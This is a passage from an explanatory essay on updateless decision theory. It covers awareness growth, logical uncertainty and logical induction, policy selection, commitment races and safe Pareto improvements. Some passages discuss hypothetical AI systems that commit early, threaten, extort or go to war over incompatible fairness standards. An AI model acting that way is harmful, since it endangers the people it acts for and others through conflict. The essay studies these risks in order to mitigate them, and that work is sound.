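Mahtani thinks the explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. On a first visit to what looks like communal accommodation, you would be only mildly surprised to find another tenant. You would be astonished to find one if Bob and the landlord were close friends whom you had often visited in their small flat. Your conscious hypotheses are the same in both cases, so something else must explain the difference. Similarly, an Alice who has spent years among reckless drivers may already be disposed to take the always-daring type seriously. Mahtani doesn't extend this account to radically new concepts, for which a person may have no prior attitude at all.

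Roussos (2024) replies in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that awareness grows in two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to cover them. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule for the second, such as reverse Bayesianism.

### How little the usual arguments require

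Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, examined what six arguments for conditionalization imply about awareness growth. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but they don't all support the same rule for new possibilities.

Two of the arguments use the prior to compare the expected value of different plans for revising one's beliefs. But the prior doesn't give probabilities to the specific ways awareness might grow, since a person who considered them would already be aware of them. These arguments therefore impose no constraint, a result Pettigrew calls "Anything Goes".

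Two others require a person's prior to be a weighted average of the probabilities she might later adopt. Otherwise her earlier and later beliefs together could lead her to accept bets that are certain to lose money. This requirement also permits almost any change in belief. She may raise a hypothesis from 50 percent to 90 percent after one discovery, provided she would have lowered it to 10 percent after a different one.

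The last two use the old prior to evaluate the new probabilities directly. If the discovery only divides an old possibility into finer ones, they require the person to keep all her old probabilities. If it adds a possibility outside the old ones, as it does for Alice, they require nothing, because her prior doesn't cover all the cases.

Pettigrew thinks keeping all the old probabilities is too strict. Suppose you give equal probabilities to your friend Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, because you know nothing about how common these views are. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions one quarter, because you would have done so if you had known about them at the start. Your probability that Jan is a liberal then rises from one third to one half, and your probability that Jan is a conservative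 falls from one third to one quarter, which also violates reverse Bayesianism.

The same reasoning could change what Alice does. She reached even odds by treating "ordinary" and "always-daring" as two equal possibilities. If she divided ordinary predictors into ten kinds and gave all eleven possibilities equal weight, the always-daring type would get 1/11. Daring would be worth about −0.91 and swerving −1, so she would dare. Whether she crashes could therefore depend on how finely she divides ordinary predictors, even though they all behave the same way.

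According to Pettigrew, the arguments bind a person only while her prior keeps its authority for her. It often loses that authority when she realizes she would have started with different probabilities had she known of the new possibility. The loss usually affects only part of the prior. For example, discovering that Jan might be a leftist gives her no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left in the wild. Schipper (2025) models something similar with an agent that ranks several priors by its confidence in each and uses the one it trusts most. Becoming aware of new possibilities can change which prior that is.

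This is a problem for the closed-minded agent, which keeps using its old prior to make choices after losing its reason to rely on it. However, Pettigrew assumes that more than one prior can be rational, and doesn't think rationality dictates which one should replace the old one. The choice matters more for an updateless agent than for an ordinary believer, who can make up for a poor choice by updating on later evidence. An open-minded Alice can plan for such evidence, but she will judge every plan by the new prior until she makes another discovery.

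### Is there a prior the agent should have had?

Open-minded updatelessness assumes that the agent can work out what prior it should have had. Macé and colleagues leave open what "should" means here. They treat the method for setting priors as an input to their theory, and favour principles that an agent could apply to whatever possibilities it is aware of. These principles may change too. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of them explained that an agent could revise its prior because it had become aware of new possibilities or because it had reflected on the principles for setting priors.

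The reader who compared this kind of exploitation with ordinary threats also found the idea of a "reconstructed prior" fishy. To reconstruct its prior, an agent must discard everything it has learned by observation while keeping everything it has learned by thinking, and the reader doubted that the two kinds of learning are so distinct.

Alice's case supports this doubt. She thought of the always-daring predictor because she saw the predictor dare. If she had tried to imagine types of predictors before the game, she might have come up with dozens. So if she divides her prior equally among the types she now has in mind, her observation affects the result, even though she was supposed to set it aside.

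A defender can correctly reply that other theories also need priors that nobody knows how to set. But a closed-minded agent has at least settled which prior it will use, while an open-minded agent has to construct a new one after each discovery. Others have to predict that new prior for the open-minded agent's commitments to influence them. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

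## Should the agent also fix its beliefs about mathematics and its own reasoning?

When an open-minded agent reconstructs its prior, it sets aside what it has learned by observation but keeps what it has learned by thinking. The argument for paying Omega seems to apply to what the agent learns by thinking too. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If the digit is odd, Omega pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

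An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has computational uncertainty about it, which means that the digit follows from what the agent knows but the agent hasn't worked it out. It gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so paying is worth $450 more than refusing, as with the coin. Then it calculates the digit and finds that it is even. An agent that would let this result change its choice is one that refuses, and it earns nothing in either branch. By its original probabilities, the agent should ignore the result and pay, even though it now knows that the branch with the $1,000 was never possible.

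Nesov (2009) proposed this version in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, six months after the original, using the 10,000th digit, which is 8. This version requires a more careful description of Omega than the coin version does. If the digit is odd and Omega just runs the agent's program, the program will calculate the digit and get "odd". An agent that pays only when it calculates "odd" would therefore pass Omega's test and win $1,000 when the digit is odd, but refuse to pay when it is even. That policy is worth $500 on average, which is better than always paying. Nesov's Omega prevents this by replacing the result of the program's calculation with "even" and checking whether the altered program pays.

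Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different. He asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega's bet were about whether 0 is even. Nesov answered that an agent can change its belief about the 10,000th digit and leave most of its other beliefs alone, whereas a change to the parity of 1 would disturb nearly everything it knows. Dai pointed out that the difficulty disappears if Omega considers only what the agent would do if told that the digit was even. But this works only if the agent believes the claim without checking it, since checking would show that it was false.

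### Why an earlier self would want the agent to pay

Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, gave an argument for paying that does not depend on these details. In it, a program that can't calculate the digit has to write a successor that can. The successor will face Omega, and the program only has to decide whether the successor should pay. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $1,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any program willing to bet on digits of pi at fair odds will accept. So if an agent always does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do, it must keep paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

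An updateless agent can lose much more than $100. In Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Omega tells an agent that values only paperclips that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and the agent confirms this with its own calculation. Because the digit is odd, this agent controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that values only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples agent now asks for control, arguing that both would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. Under a prior that gives odd and even equal probability, the swap would have raised the expected number of paperclips from 5 × 10⁹ to 5 × 10¹⁹. An updateless agent with that prior hands over its universe and gets no paperclips.

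Ignoring a coin toss usually does an agent little harm, because hardly anything else depends on how the coin fell, but calculations matter almost everywhere. An engineer needs them to tell whether a bridge will stand, and an updateless agent needs them even to find out which policy its prior ranks highest.

A fixed prior over mathematics therefore has to let the agent use most of its calculations. Slepnev (2013) proposed a test in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*. An agent following the right theory should pay in the digit-of-pi mugging, but it should calculate the digit if somebody offers it a straight bet. Suppose the bet has the same stakes, so that the agent wins $1,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and nobody predicts the agent's choice. Accepting blindly is worth $450, while calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd is worth $500. An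 agent that uses its original probabilities to choose between "accept" and "decline" will accept blindly and miss the extra $50.

Building on work with Paul Christiano and an earlier idea of Dai's, Slepnev proposed a solution in which the agent chooses which program to run next instead of which answer to give. One such program is "Calculate the digit and accept if it is odd", and the agent can see, without knowing the digit, that this program is worth $500. In the mugging, the best program is to pay regardless of the digit.

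To compare programs, the agent has to reason about a world in which the digit is odd, even if that is a contradiction from which anything follows. Slepnev handled this by sampling proofs at random, with a probability that depends on their length. The agent estimates how often a valid proof that mentions a program's payoff concludes that it is, say, $1,000. The hope is that the ordinary consequences of paying have short proofs, while the absurd ones have only long proofs. The construction works only "given a suitable prior" over mathematical theories, which leaves open where an agent would get one.

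### Beliefs as market prices

Ordinary probability theory can't supply a prior of this kind. It requires an agent to be certain of whatever follows from its certainties, and the trillionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi. A perfectly coherent agent would therefore know the digit from the start.

The leading account of how a reasoner can be uncertain about mathematics and its own reasoning is logical induction, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and presented in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). According to an abridged version of the paper, the account has to explain why thinking about a mathematical sentence may rightly move its probability from 10 percent to nearly 0 or 100 without any new observation, while no amount of thought about a fair coin will move the probability of heads from 50 percent.

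Logical induction treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the share costs 50 cents on a given day, the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50 percent that day. Traders can use any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader, risking only a limited sum, can make unlimited profits over time by trading at its prices.

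Suppose the market charges 70 cents for a share in "this digit is odd" for each successive digit of pi, before anyone has calculated that digit. About half the digits are odd, so a trader who sells one share per digit makes 20 cents each time on average, and over endless digits the profits would grow without limit. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore settle near 50 cents for digits it hasn't had time to calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can meet the criterion, and that its prices have many other good properties.

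Nearly all of these guarantees concern the long run. The criterion rules out unlimited profits, but traders can still make limited profits from mistakes in early prices. A market could open with "the trillionth digit is odd" at 5 cents. At that price, paying Omega is worth 0.05 × $1,000 − 0.95 × $100 = −$45, so an agent that froze its prior on the first day would refuse. At 60 cents, it would value paying at $560. The agent pays if the opening price is above about 9 cents (1/11 of a dollar), and the criterion doesn't determine whether it will be.

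Demski and colleagues call this prior "terrible", because the early beliefs of a logical inductor can be almost anything. The agent must also work out what its own program will do and what would result from each policy, so its early beliefs about these may be just as arbitrary as those about digits of pi. A logical inductor normally recovers because traders profit from its mistakes until the prices improve. Freezing the prices on the first day prevents this correction, which is what makes logical induction useful.

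### Choosing a policy after limited thought

A natural response is to let the market run for a while before relying on it. Demski (2017) worked this out in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* for an agent with n steps of thought. The agent runs its logical inductor for a smaller number of steps, f(n), and uses the resulting prices to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the prices after all n steps and returns an action. If f(n) is the square root of n, an agent with a million steps chooses its policy after a thousand, and that policy determines how the agent acts on the prices it has after the full million.

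In the mugging, such an agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps. When it chooses its policy, odd and even still cost about 50 cents each, so a policy of paying looks best. It may calculate the digit afterwards, but its policy doesn't use the result. If somebody offers a straight bet on the digit, the agent chooses a policy that uses the result.

The method also helps in Newcomb's problem when the agent can out-think the predictor. Suppose the boxes are closed this time, and the predictor has an hour to work out whether the agent will leave the $1,000 behind, while the agent has a year to think. An agent that acts on everything it can work out will calculate what the predictor did, see that the contents no longer depend on its choice, and take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this from the agent's general design, so it leaves out the $1 million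 and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent chooses its policy after only a minute of thought, which the predictor can reproduce, the best policy is to take one box whatever its later calculations show, and it gets $1 million.

Demski (2018), in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, contrasts Newcomb's problem with the mugging. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that ignores its later calculations about the predictor is better off in the situation it is actually in, whereas an agent that pays Omega in the mugging benefits only another possible self that it no longer believes exists. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, that other self could not have existed. The case for ignoring some calculations is therefore much stronger in Newcomb's problem than in the mugging.

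Choosing f is difficult. Suppose the agent needs a day to calculate the trillionth digit and a second to calculate the thousandth. If it thinks for an hour before choosing a policy, it will pay in a mugging based on the trillionth digit but refuse in one based on the thousandth. To pay in both, it would have to choose its policy in under a second, when its beliefs about everything else might still be absurd. Demski considers this a real tradeoff and calls the method a "dirty trick", because it gives no guidance on how long to think. The agent should stop thinking once its beliefs are sensible but before it learns anything it would do better to ignore, which may not be possible.

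The method fails on some problems for any f that keeps growing. In one that Demski calls Troll Bridge, an agent occasionally takes a random action to explore, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses at random. Crossing on purpose is safe. But suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only at random, so crossing would indeed lead to an explosion. Löb's theorem states, roughly, that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. The agent therefore eventually proves that crossing is disastrous, and it avoids a bridge that it could have crossed safely. With a smaller f, the agent only finds the proof later. Demski offered this as a sketch, and one reader doubted that the proof would go through if a trader with most of the market's money bet on crossing.

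The agent also can't reconsider its policy. If it chose badly after its minute of thought, a year of further thought helps only if the policy happens to include a way of finding and copying better policies.

### Can the agent ignore only the harmful results?

A reader of Demski's post suggested adding a step in which a still earlier market decides how to use the early one. Martín Soto later replied that he and Demski had tried something similar in 2023, when they attempted to build an updateless agent on logical induction by imposing extra conditions on its beliefs. According to Soto, additional levels better protect the agent against learning too much, but they leave more of the decision to a very early market, which makes more silly choices. Demski and colleagues judge that the version of updateless decision theory from the 2023 work is not very good. The work also produced no theorem showing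 that such an agent would not modify itself.

The attempt left open which results the agent should update on. Soto thinks a procedure for choosing them would face the same tradeoff he described to Yudkowsky. If the procedure uses all the agent's information, it gives others something to exploit, and if it ignores that information, it is another policy chosen in ignorance. Soto says he and Demski originally wanted both the full value of information and the full strategic gain from ignoring it, but he now considers that combination impossible by definition.

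This rules out a solution that is perfect in every environment, but a good one may still be possible in the environments that agents are likely to meet. Demski and colleagues still hope for an agent that acts as if it had updated on a calculation whenever that is advantageous. They model this on the mugging with demonstration flips, in which the agent should take the flips into account exactly when Omega does. Such an agent would ignore the digit of pi when dealing with Omega but rely on its calculations when building a bridge, so even a terrible prior would do less damage.

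To get there, they need a notion of "observation" that covers thinking. They propose to treat the agent's entire list of prices as what it observes, so that a policy gives an action for every list it might come to have. But a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence that spells out all of tomorrow's prices is far too long to be among them. Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work that they describe, fills the gap by setting prices for these long sentences so that

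today's price of φ = Σ P(tomorrow's prices are Q) · Q(φ), summed over the possible price lists Q

For example, if a share costs 50 cents today, the agent might expect it to cost 10 or 90 cents tomorrow with equal probability. Thinking then looks like an ordinary update from one set of prices to the next. Eisenstat's condition still allows an agent to be certain that its prices will never change, in which case every discovery would be an event it had given probability zero.

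Demski and colleagues therefore suggest two further conditions. The agent's expectation of a sum should equal the sum of its expectations. If it believes that something holds for every number, it should also believe it for each particular number, however long the sentence stating it. They conjecture, without proof, that some version of these conditions will be enough, but say it is not yet clear how to make an agent update when it should.

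Even if the conjecture is right, the agent would use its early beliefs to decide what is advantageous. An early market that overrated the chance of meeting Omega, or misjudged which calculations Omega takes into account, would lead the agent to ignore results that it should have used. The conditions would have to make the early market reliable about other agents in particular, but none of them refers to other agents.

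### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One reader of Soto's 2024 essay preferred to give up on fixing mathematical beliefs and have the agent update on everything it calculates while staying updateless about everything it observes. Such an agent pays Omega when the bet is on a coin and refuses when the bet is on the trillionth digit of pi. The advantage is that it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly and never has to rely on the prices of a market that has only just opened.

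Each digit-of-pi mugging the agent turns down costs it $450 by its original probabilities. The reader accepted this cost because such muggings are probably rare, and they may be even rarer than they seem. Nesov pointed out in a 2009 post that if Omega picks the position of the digit at random, the choice of position works like a coin toss. Even an agent that knew every digit of pi would not know in advance whether Omega would pick a position with an even digit. The agent learns the position by observation, so it should disregard that information and pay. It refuses only if Omega was always going to use the trillionth digit.

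The loss in Newcomb's problem with the slower predictor is more serious. The rule leaves the agent with $1,000 instead of $1 million, and the agent itself bears that loss, rather than an impossible version of it.

The reader suggested that the agent could make up for such losses by binding itself when necessary, for instance by building another agent that ignores the calculation. Slepnev's program with a smarter successor would do this. Soto objected that the agent would have to commit itself before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be a bad one. But an agent that usually updates on its calculations can at least save commitments for problems it has already recognized, so it risks fewer early mistakes than an agent that freezes all its mathematical beliefs.

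Soto also questioned whether there is a clear line between the two kinds of fact, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that one can sharply separate truths of logic and meaning from truths about the world. The reader saw no difficulty, because one can specify a prior over universes and a channel through which observations arrive, and count whatever the agent works out internally as calculation. This definition is clear enough to program, but it can give odd results. An agent that reads on a calculator's display that the trillionth digit is even has made an observation and should still pay Omega, but if it then does the same calculation itself, it should refuse.

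Even if everybody drew the line in the same place, other agents might not follow the rule. Soto would follow it if all the others were sure to, but thinks this unlikely, because powerful agents may start with very different priors and commit before they have learned enough to agree. Even a few agents that don't follow the rule could matter a good deal in Chicken. If Alice updates on all her calculations and can work out that her opponent will dare, she swerves, so an opponent that won't change its plan in response to any calculation about Alice can dare safely.

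## What happens when several agents commit early?

An opponent that won't change its plan in response to anything about Alice can dare safely only if she responds to that plan. If she has stopped responding too, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents can push each other into this position. In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others will do.

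Kokotajlo's agents choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and yield to any threat they believe. If two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, since the other then does better by swerving. Each therefore wants to throw out its wheel before it learns that the other has done so.

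Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each knows about the other when it decides, not on clock time. Suppose one agent works out on Monday that the other will bind itself on Tuesday, and so plans to swerve. The Tuesday agent has won the race, although it acted later.

When several agents can commit early, thinking before committing is risky. Soto's 2024 essay describes a player who starts to wonder whether the opponent will be aggressive. Further thought might convince the player that the opponent will be, and so give the player a reason to back down. An opponent who foresaw this would have a reason to be aggressive. To avoid this, the player commits to aggression at once, based on a few vague impressions.

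In a game of Chicken, an updateless agent doesn't have to fear thinking about the other driver, but it still has to use its prior to decide whether its driving should depend on what it works out about them. If it decides "no", it has in effect committed itself, like a driver who throws out the steering wheel. For this reason, Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

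The following table uses the earlier payoffs for Chicken, but Alice now faces Bob, who predicts no better than she does. Each must choose without seeing the other's choice. Suppose that if both stay flexible, each is equally likely to be the one who swerves, so each gets −0.5 on average.

| | Bob stays flexible | Bob commits to daring |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays flexible | −0.5 each | Alice −1, Bob 0 |
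| Alice commits to daring | Alice 0, Bob −1 | −10 each |

Let y be the probability, according to Alice, that Bob will stay flexible and so yield if she commits. The two options are worth

Committing: −10(1 − y)

Staying flexible: −0.5y − (1 − y)

Committing is better if y is above 18/19, or about 95 percent. Suppose Alice and Bob are each 97 percent sure that the other will stay flexible. Each expects −0.3 from committing and about −0.5 from staying flexible, so both commit, and each gets −10. Both calculated correctly but were wrong about the other. They might have noticed this by asking whether the other was reasoning the same way, but the pressure to commit first discourages asking.

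If both agents had accurate beliefs, the game would be fairly harmless. If each committed with probability 1/19, neither could do better by changing its behaviour. They would crash once in 361 games, and each would average about −0.53, hardly worse than −0.5. The danger comes from the pressure to commit before one's beliefs are accurate. This pressure is greater for agents that don't mind conflict much. If Alice lost only 2 units in a crash, she would commit whenever y was above two thirds.

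One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. A driver wearing a blindfold can't see the other driver throw out the steering wheel, and if both wear one, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is rather like a commitment, because the driver then has to act on its prior. If two blindfolded drivers are each 97 percent sure that the other will swerve, both go straight and crash.

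Kokotajlo describes the race to commit as a conflict between individual and common interest. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing before the others. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself. When readers asked what would have gone wrong, he had no clear example, but thought that every version of updatelessness he knew would have led to some disastrous behaviour.

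### Demands that don't fit together

Agents can also clash without rushing to commit. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that if two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. They may also have different priors, so the demand each agent considers optimal under its own prior may be incompatible with the other's.

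*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. The assistants are programs that can read each other's code, but each person has to choose a program without knowing the other's choice.

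Suppose the first person thinks the other assistant is accommodating with probability c. An accommodating assistant asks for Slot 2 but gives way to a program that always insists on Slot 1. An assistant that isn't accommodating insists on Slot 2 whatever happens. Always insisting on Slot 1 is then worth 3c, and always accepting Slot 2 is worth 1, so insisting is better if c is above one third. If each person puts the chance at one half, both choose programs that insist, and the two people never meet, even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because once chosen, neither program can respond to what it reads.

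A sense of fairness can produce the same result. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard answers to the question of how to divide something, and they can differ. Suppose that Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide, that they get nothing if they disagree, and that Bob has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could gain, which is 100 for Alice and 50 for Bob, so she gets about 67 and he gets about 33. If Alice will accept no less than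 67 and Bob will accept no less than 50, they cannot agree, even though each demand is fair under one of the two solutions.

### Would more intelligent agents coordinate?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that act like idiots when they meet an apparently committed opponent. Suppose he has $10 to divide with someone and considers $5 each fair. The other person demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand would bring in slightly less than $5 on average, however early the other person committed to it.

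A reader of Soto's essay proposed the same idea for Chicken, daring just often enough that a bully regrets bullying. Suppose Alice stays flexible but dares with probability q if she finds that Bob has committed. Bob then averages −10q, compared with −0.5 if he had stayed flexible, so he regrets committing if q is above 5 percent. At 5 percent, Alice averages −1.45 against a committed Bob instead of −1. The policy can therefore deter Bob at little loss to Alice, provided that he knows about it before he commits.

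DiGiovanni objects that Bob may not know or care. Alice refuses to adapt her policy to Bob's because she doesn't want him to exploit her, and Bob can refuse to adapt to hers for the same reason. Derek Parfit described a similar failure in 1984. On a desert island, a man with a bomb enslaves another by threatening to blow them both up. The slave frees himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. The man with the bomb later forgets this and repeats his threat to get a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it had been rational for the slave to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it.

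Soto adds that the bully might use the same strategy one level up, punishing Alice more the further her idea of a fair share is from its own, to give her a reason to adopt its idea. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would not reward an opponent for trying to be more sophisticated than they are. Soto considers this principle itself a notion of fairness, which agents with other early beliefs might not share.

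Yudkowsky's rule limits the damage from such disagreements. Suppose Alice and Bob both follow it, but she judges fairness by Kalai–Smorodinsky and he judges it by Nash. If Bob demands 50, Alice thinks he deserves 33 and accepts with probability just below two thirds. If Alice demands 67, Bob thinks she deserves 50 and accepts with probability just below three quarters. They fail to reach a deal a quarter to a third of the time, which is a serious loss but much better than certain war.

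Yudkowsky later explained that he had only been describing properties a solution should have, and that he didn't know how to resolve a basic structural issue. Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He finds it plausible that everyone will try to win commitment races as cleverly as they can.

Some readers thought that updateless agents could not race. One argued that such an agent discovers what its decision was always going to be, rather than making it at a particular moment, so neither agent can decide first. Soto accepted that in some sense there is already a mathematical fact about what each will do, but neither agent knows this fact while it is still reasoning. If Alice believes that Bob is roughly simulating her, she may conclude that an aggressive decision makes him more likely to yield, and she may stop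 thinking before she discovers a reason to be cautious. Soto conceded that the race needs rather odd beliefs, but thought that an AI system might have them early on. Even if the reader is right, two agents could still discover that they were always going to make incompatible demands.

According to another argument, updateless agents don't need to commit early because they can always do what a wiser version of their past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni agrees that this would prevent careless commitments, such as one by an agent that had never heard of a rival theory of fairness. But the wiser past self would still want to keep its demand independent of the other side's. Kokotajlo adds that it is hard to decide how much of the agent's present wisdom the past self should have. If the past self knows that threats are likely, it may plan to give in to them, and others will bully the agent.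 If it knows too little, it may commit to something stupid.

A more promising reply is that the agents may think alike. If Alice decides to stop thinking and commit, an opponent who resembles her will probably do the same. In Chicken, a small chance of this is enough to deter her. Suppose she thinks Bob will copy her choice with probability k and will otherwise stay flexible. Committing is worth −10k and staying flexible is worth −0.5, so she commits only if k is below 5 percent.

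DiGiovanni doubts that such links are common. Two agents may follow the same decision theory and still model the situation differently or notice different evidence. An agent that expects its opponent to give in also has an incentive to make its reasoning independent of the opponent's, if it can. However, a crash here would be so bad that Alice doesn't need to be sure of the link to hold back. This reply is weaker when conflict does little harm. With a crash worth −2, the threshold for k rises to 25 percent.

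Yudkowsky also expects superintelligent agents to be intelligent enough to find an outcome that none of them could improve on without making another worse off. Soto answers that greater intelligence helps most with tasks of fixed difficulty. Making a Go program stronger helps it beat a given human, but not a copy of itself. Bargaining is like playing against the copy, because as all the players become more intelligent, they get better at coordinating but also at tricking one another out of a larger share. Coordination might improve faster than trickery, but Soto regards that as an extra assumption that needs its own argument. He thinks it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same high level of updatelessness and also coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

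*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) gave a more specific argument for optimism about artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Two such agents have to divide a pie, and each decides on its claim before it simulates the other, so neither can intimidate the other first. They have no need to hurry, so they can choose carefully. If each claims 49 percent, they have no conflict. If each claims 51 percent, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent. Each also destroys half a percent of the pie from the other's share for every percent its own share falls below 51. Each punishment lowers a share and so triggers more punishment, until both are left with 47 percent.

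Under this rule, small mistakes do less damage than large ones. If each agent claims 60 percent, both end up with 20 percent, and if each claims two thirds, both get nothing. Within days, the post's author also found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could sensibly make an exception for opponents that bound themselves to an extreme demand without foreseeing the exception. Giving in to them avoids a fight and doesn't encourage such demands, because these opponents weren't counting on it. But if agents make this exception, opponents that bind themselves blindly win after all.

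### Delayed commitments

If agents can't be relied on to coordinate, it may help to change how they commit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that people will want AI systems that can make credible commitments, because commitments help parties cooperate when they don't trust each other, but warns that the same ability could enable extortion and brinkmanship. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

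One proposal would prevent such accidents by making every commitment provisional at first. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and a commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ends, each agent files a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw its commitment. An agent may make this decision depend on the decisions of agents that registered earlier, but not on those of agents that registered later.

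Suppose Alice registers "I dare", and a second later Bob, who hasn't seen her commitment, registers the same thing. In ordinary Chicken, they would now crash. Under this system, Alice files "confirm" and Bob files "withdraw if Alice confirms", so he swerves. The decisions have to be secret, or the agents would race to confirm first. The system therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment, so Alice can't safely tell Bob what she has filed.

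A further rule lets the earlier agent make its decision depend on a later offer. In the proposal's example, a driver who dares while the other swerves gains 10, and a driver who swerves loses 20. Bob offers to stop his car, admit that Alice is the tougher driver and pay her 1 unit if she withdraws. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

Agents would still race to register first under the proposal, though losing would no longer be disastrous. Persuading agents to use the system is a harder problem, because an agent that can bind itself elsewhere can avoid the delay. The system also does not stop Bob from confirming anyway in the hope that Alice will back down. An updateless Bob would do this if his prior made him confident enough that she would, so the delay helps only agents whose policies make use of it.

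### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach lets the agents bargain as they like but makes failures less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used, and makes at least one party better off in at least some cases. For example, two parties who would go to war over a territory could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, giving each side the same chance of getting the territory as it would have of winning the war.

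A surrogate goal works in a similar way. An agent adopts an extra goal so that a threatener can target it instead of what the agent originally cared about. If the agent is as likely to give in as before, the threatener loses nothing by switching targets, and a threat that is carried out does less harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the research organisation in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017.

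In their 2024 paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the idea to programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default strategy. If the defaults would clash and both programs are willing to renegotiate to the same better outcome, they choose that outcome. In the scheduling game, two assistants that insist on different slots could renegotiate to Slot 3, and each person would get 1 instead of 0. If only one assistant is willing to renegotiate, both keep to their defaults. A player therefore loses nothing by being willing, as long as the other player doesn't punish willingness.

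The players may still disagree about which better outcome to choose. To address this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other program accepts. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well with a program that guarantees everyone a minimum payoff. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the scheduling game, this is 1 for each person. Offering the other side more than its minimum might give it a reason to hold out. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can fail to do better than these minimums, so the method avoids the worst results but doesn't determine who gets the larger share.

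In Chicken, the guaranteed minimum is −1, the payoff from giving in. This is far better than −10, but it may change how the drivers behave. If a clash between two committed drivers leaves each with −1, Alice loses nothing by committing. Against a committed Bob she gets −1 either way, and against a flexible Bob she gets 0 instead of −0.5. Bob reasons likewise, so both commit and each gets −1. Without the agreement, drivers with accurate beliefs would have averaged −0.53. An improvement that is safe for any fixed pair of strategies can therefore leave both worse off once they adjust their strategies to it. (If the agreed remedy gave each −0.5, they would still both commit, but it would do them no harm.)

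DiGiovanni recognizes this danger in the 2026 agenda and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Other agents can be expected to join an agreement only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands, and it is an open question how to state that condition precisely. The same difficulty affects Yudkowsky's earlier idea, in which an agent that rejects an offer replies with a series of counteroffers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. If both agents do this, they eventually meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than a fight. DiGiovanni objected that an agent confident of winning without a fight might refuse to take part, because an opponent that knew the worst conflict was ruled out would make bolder demands.

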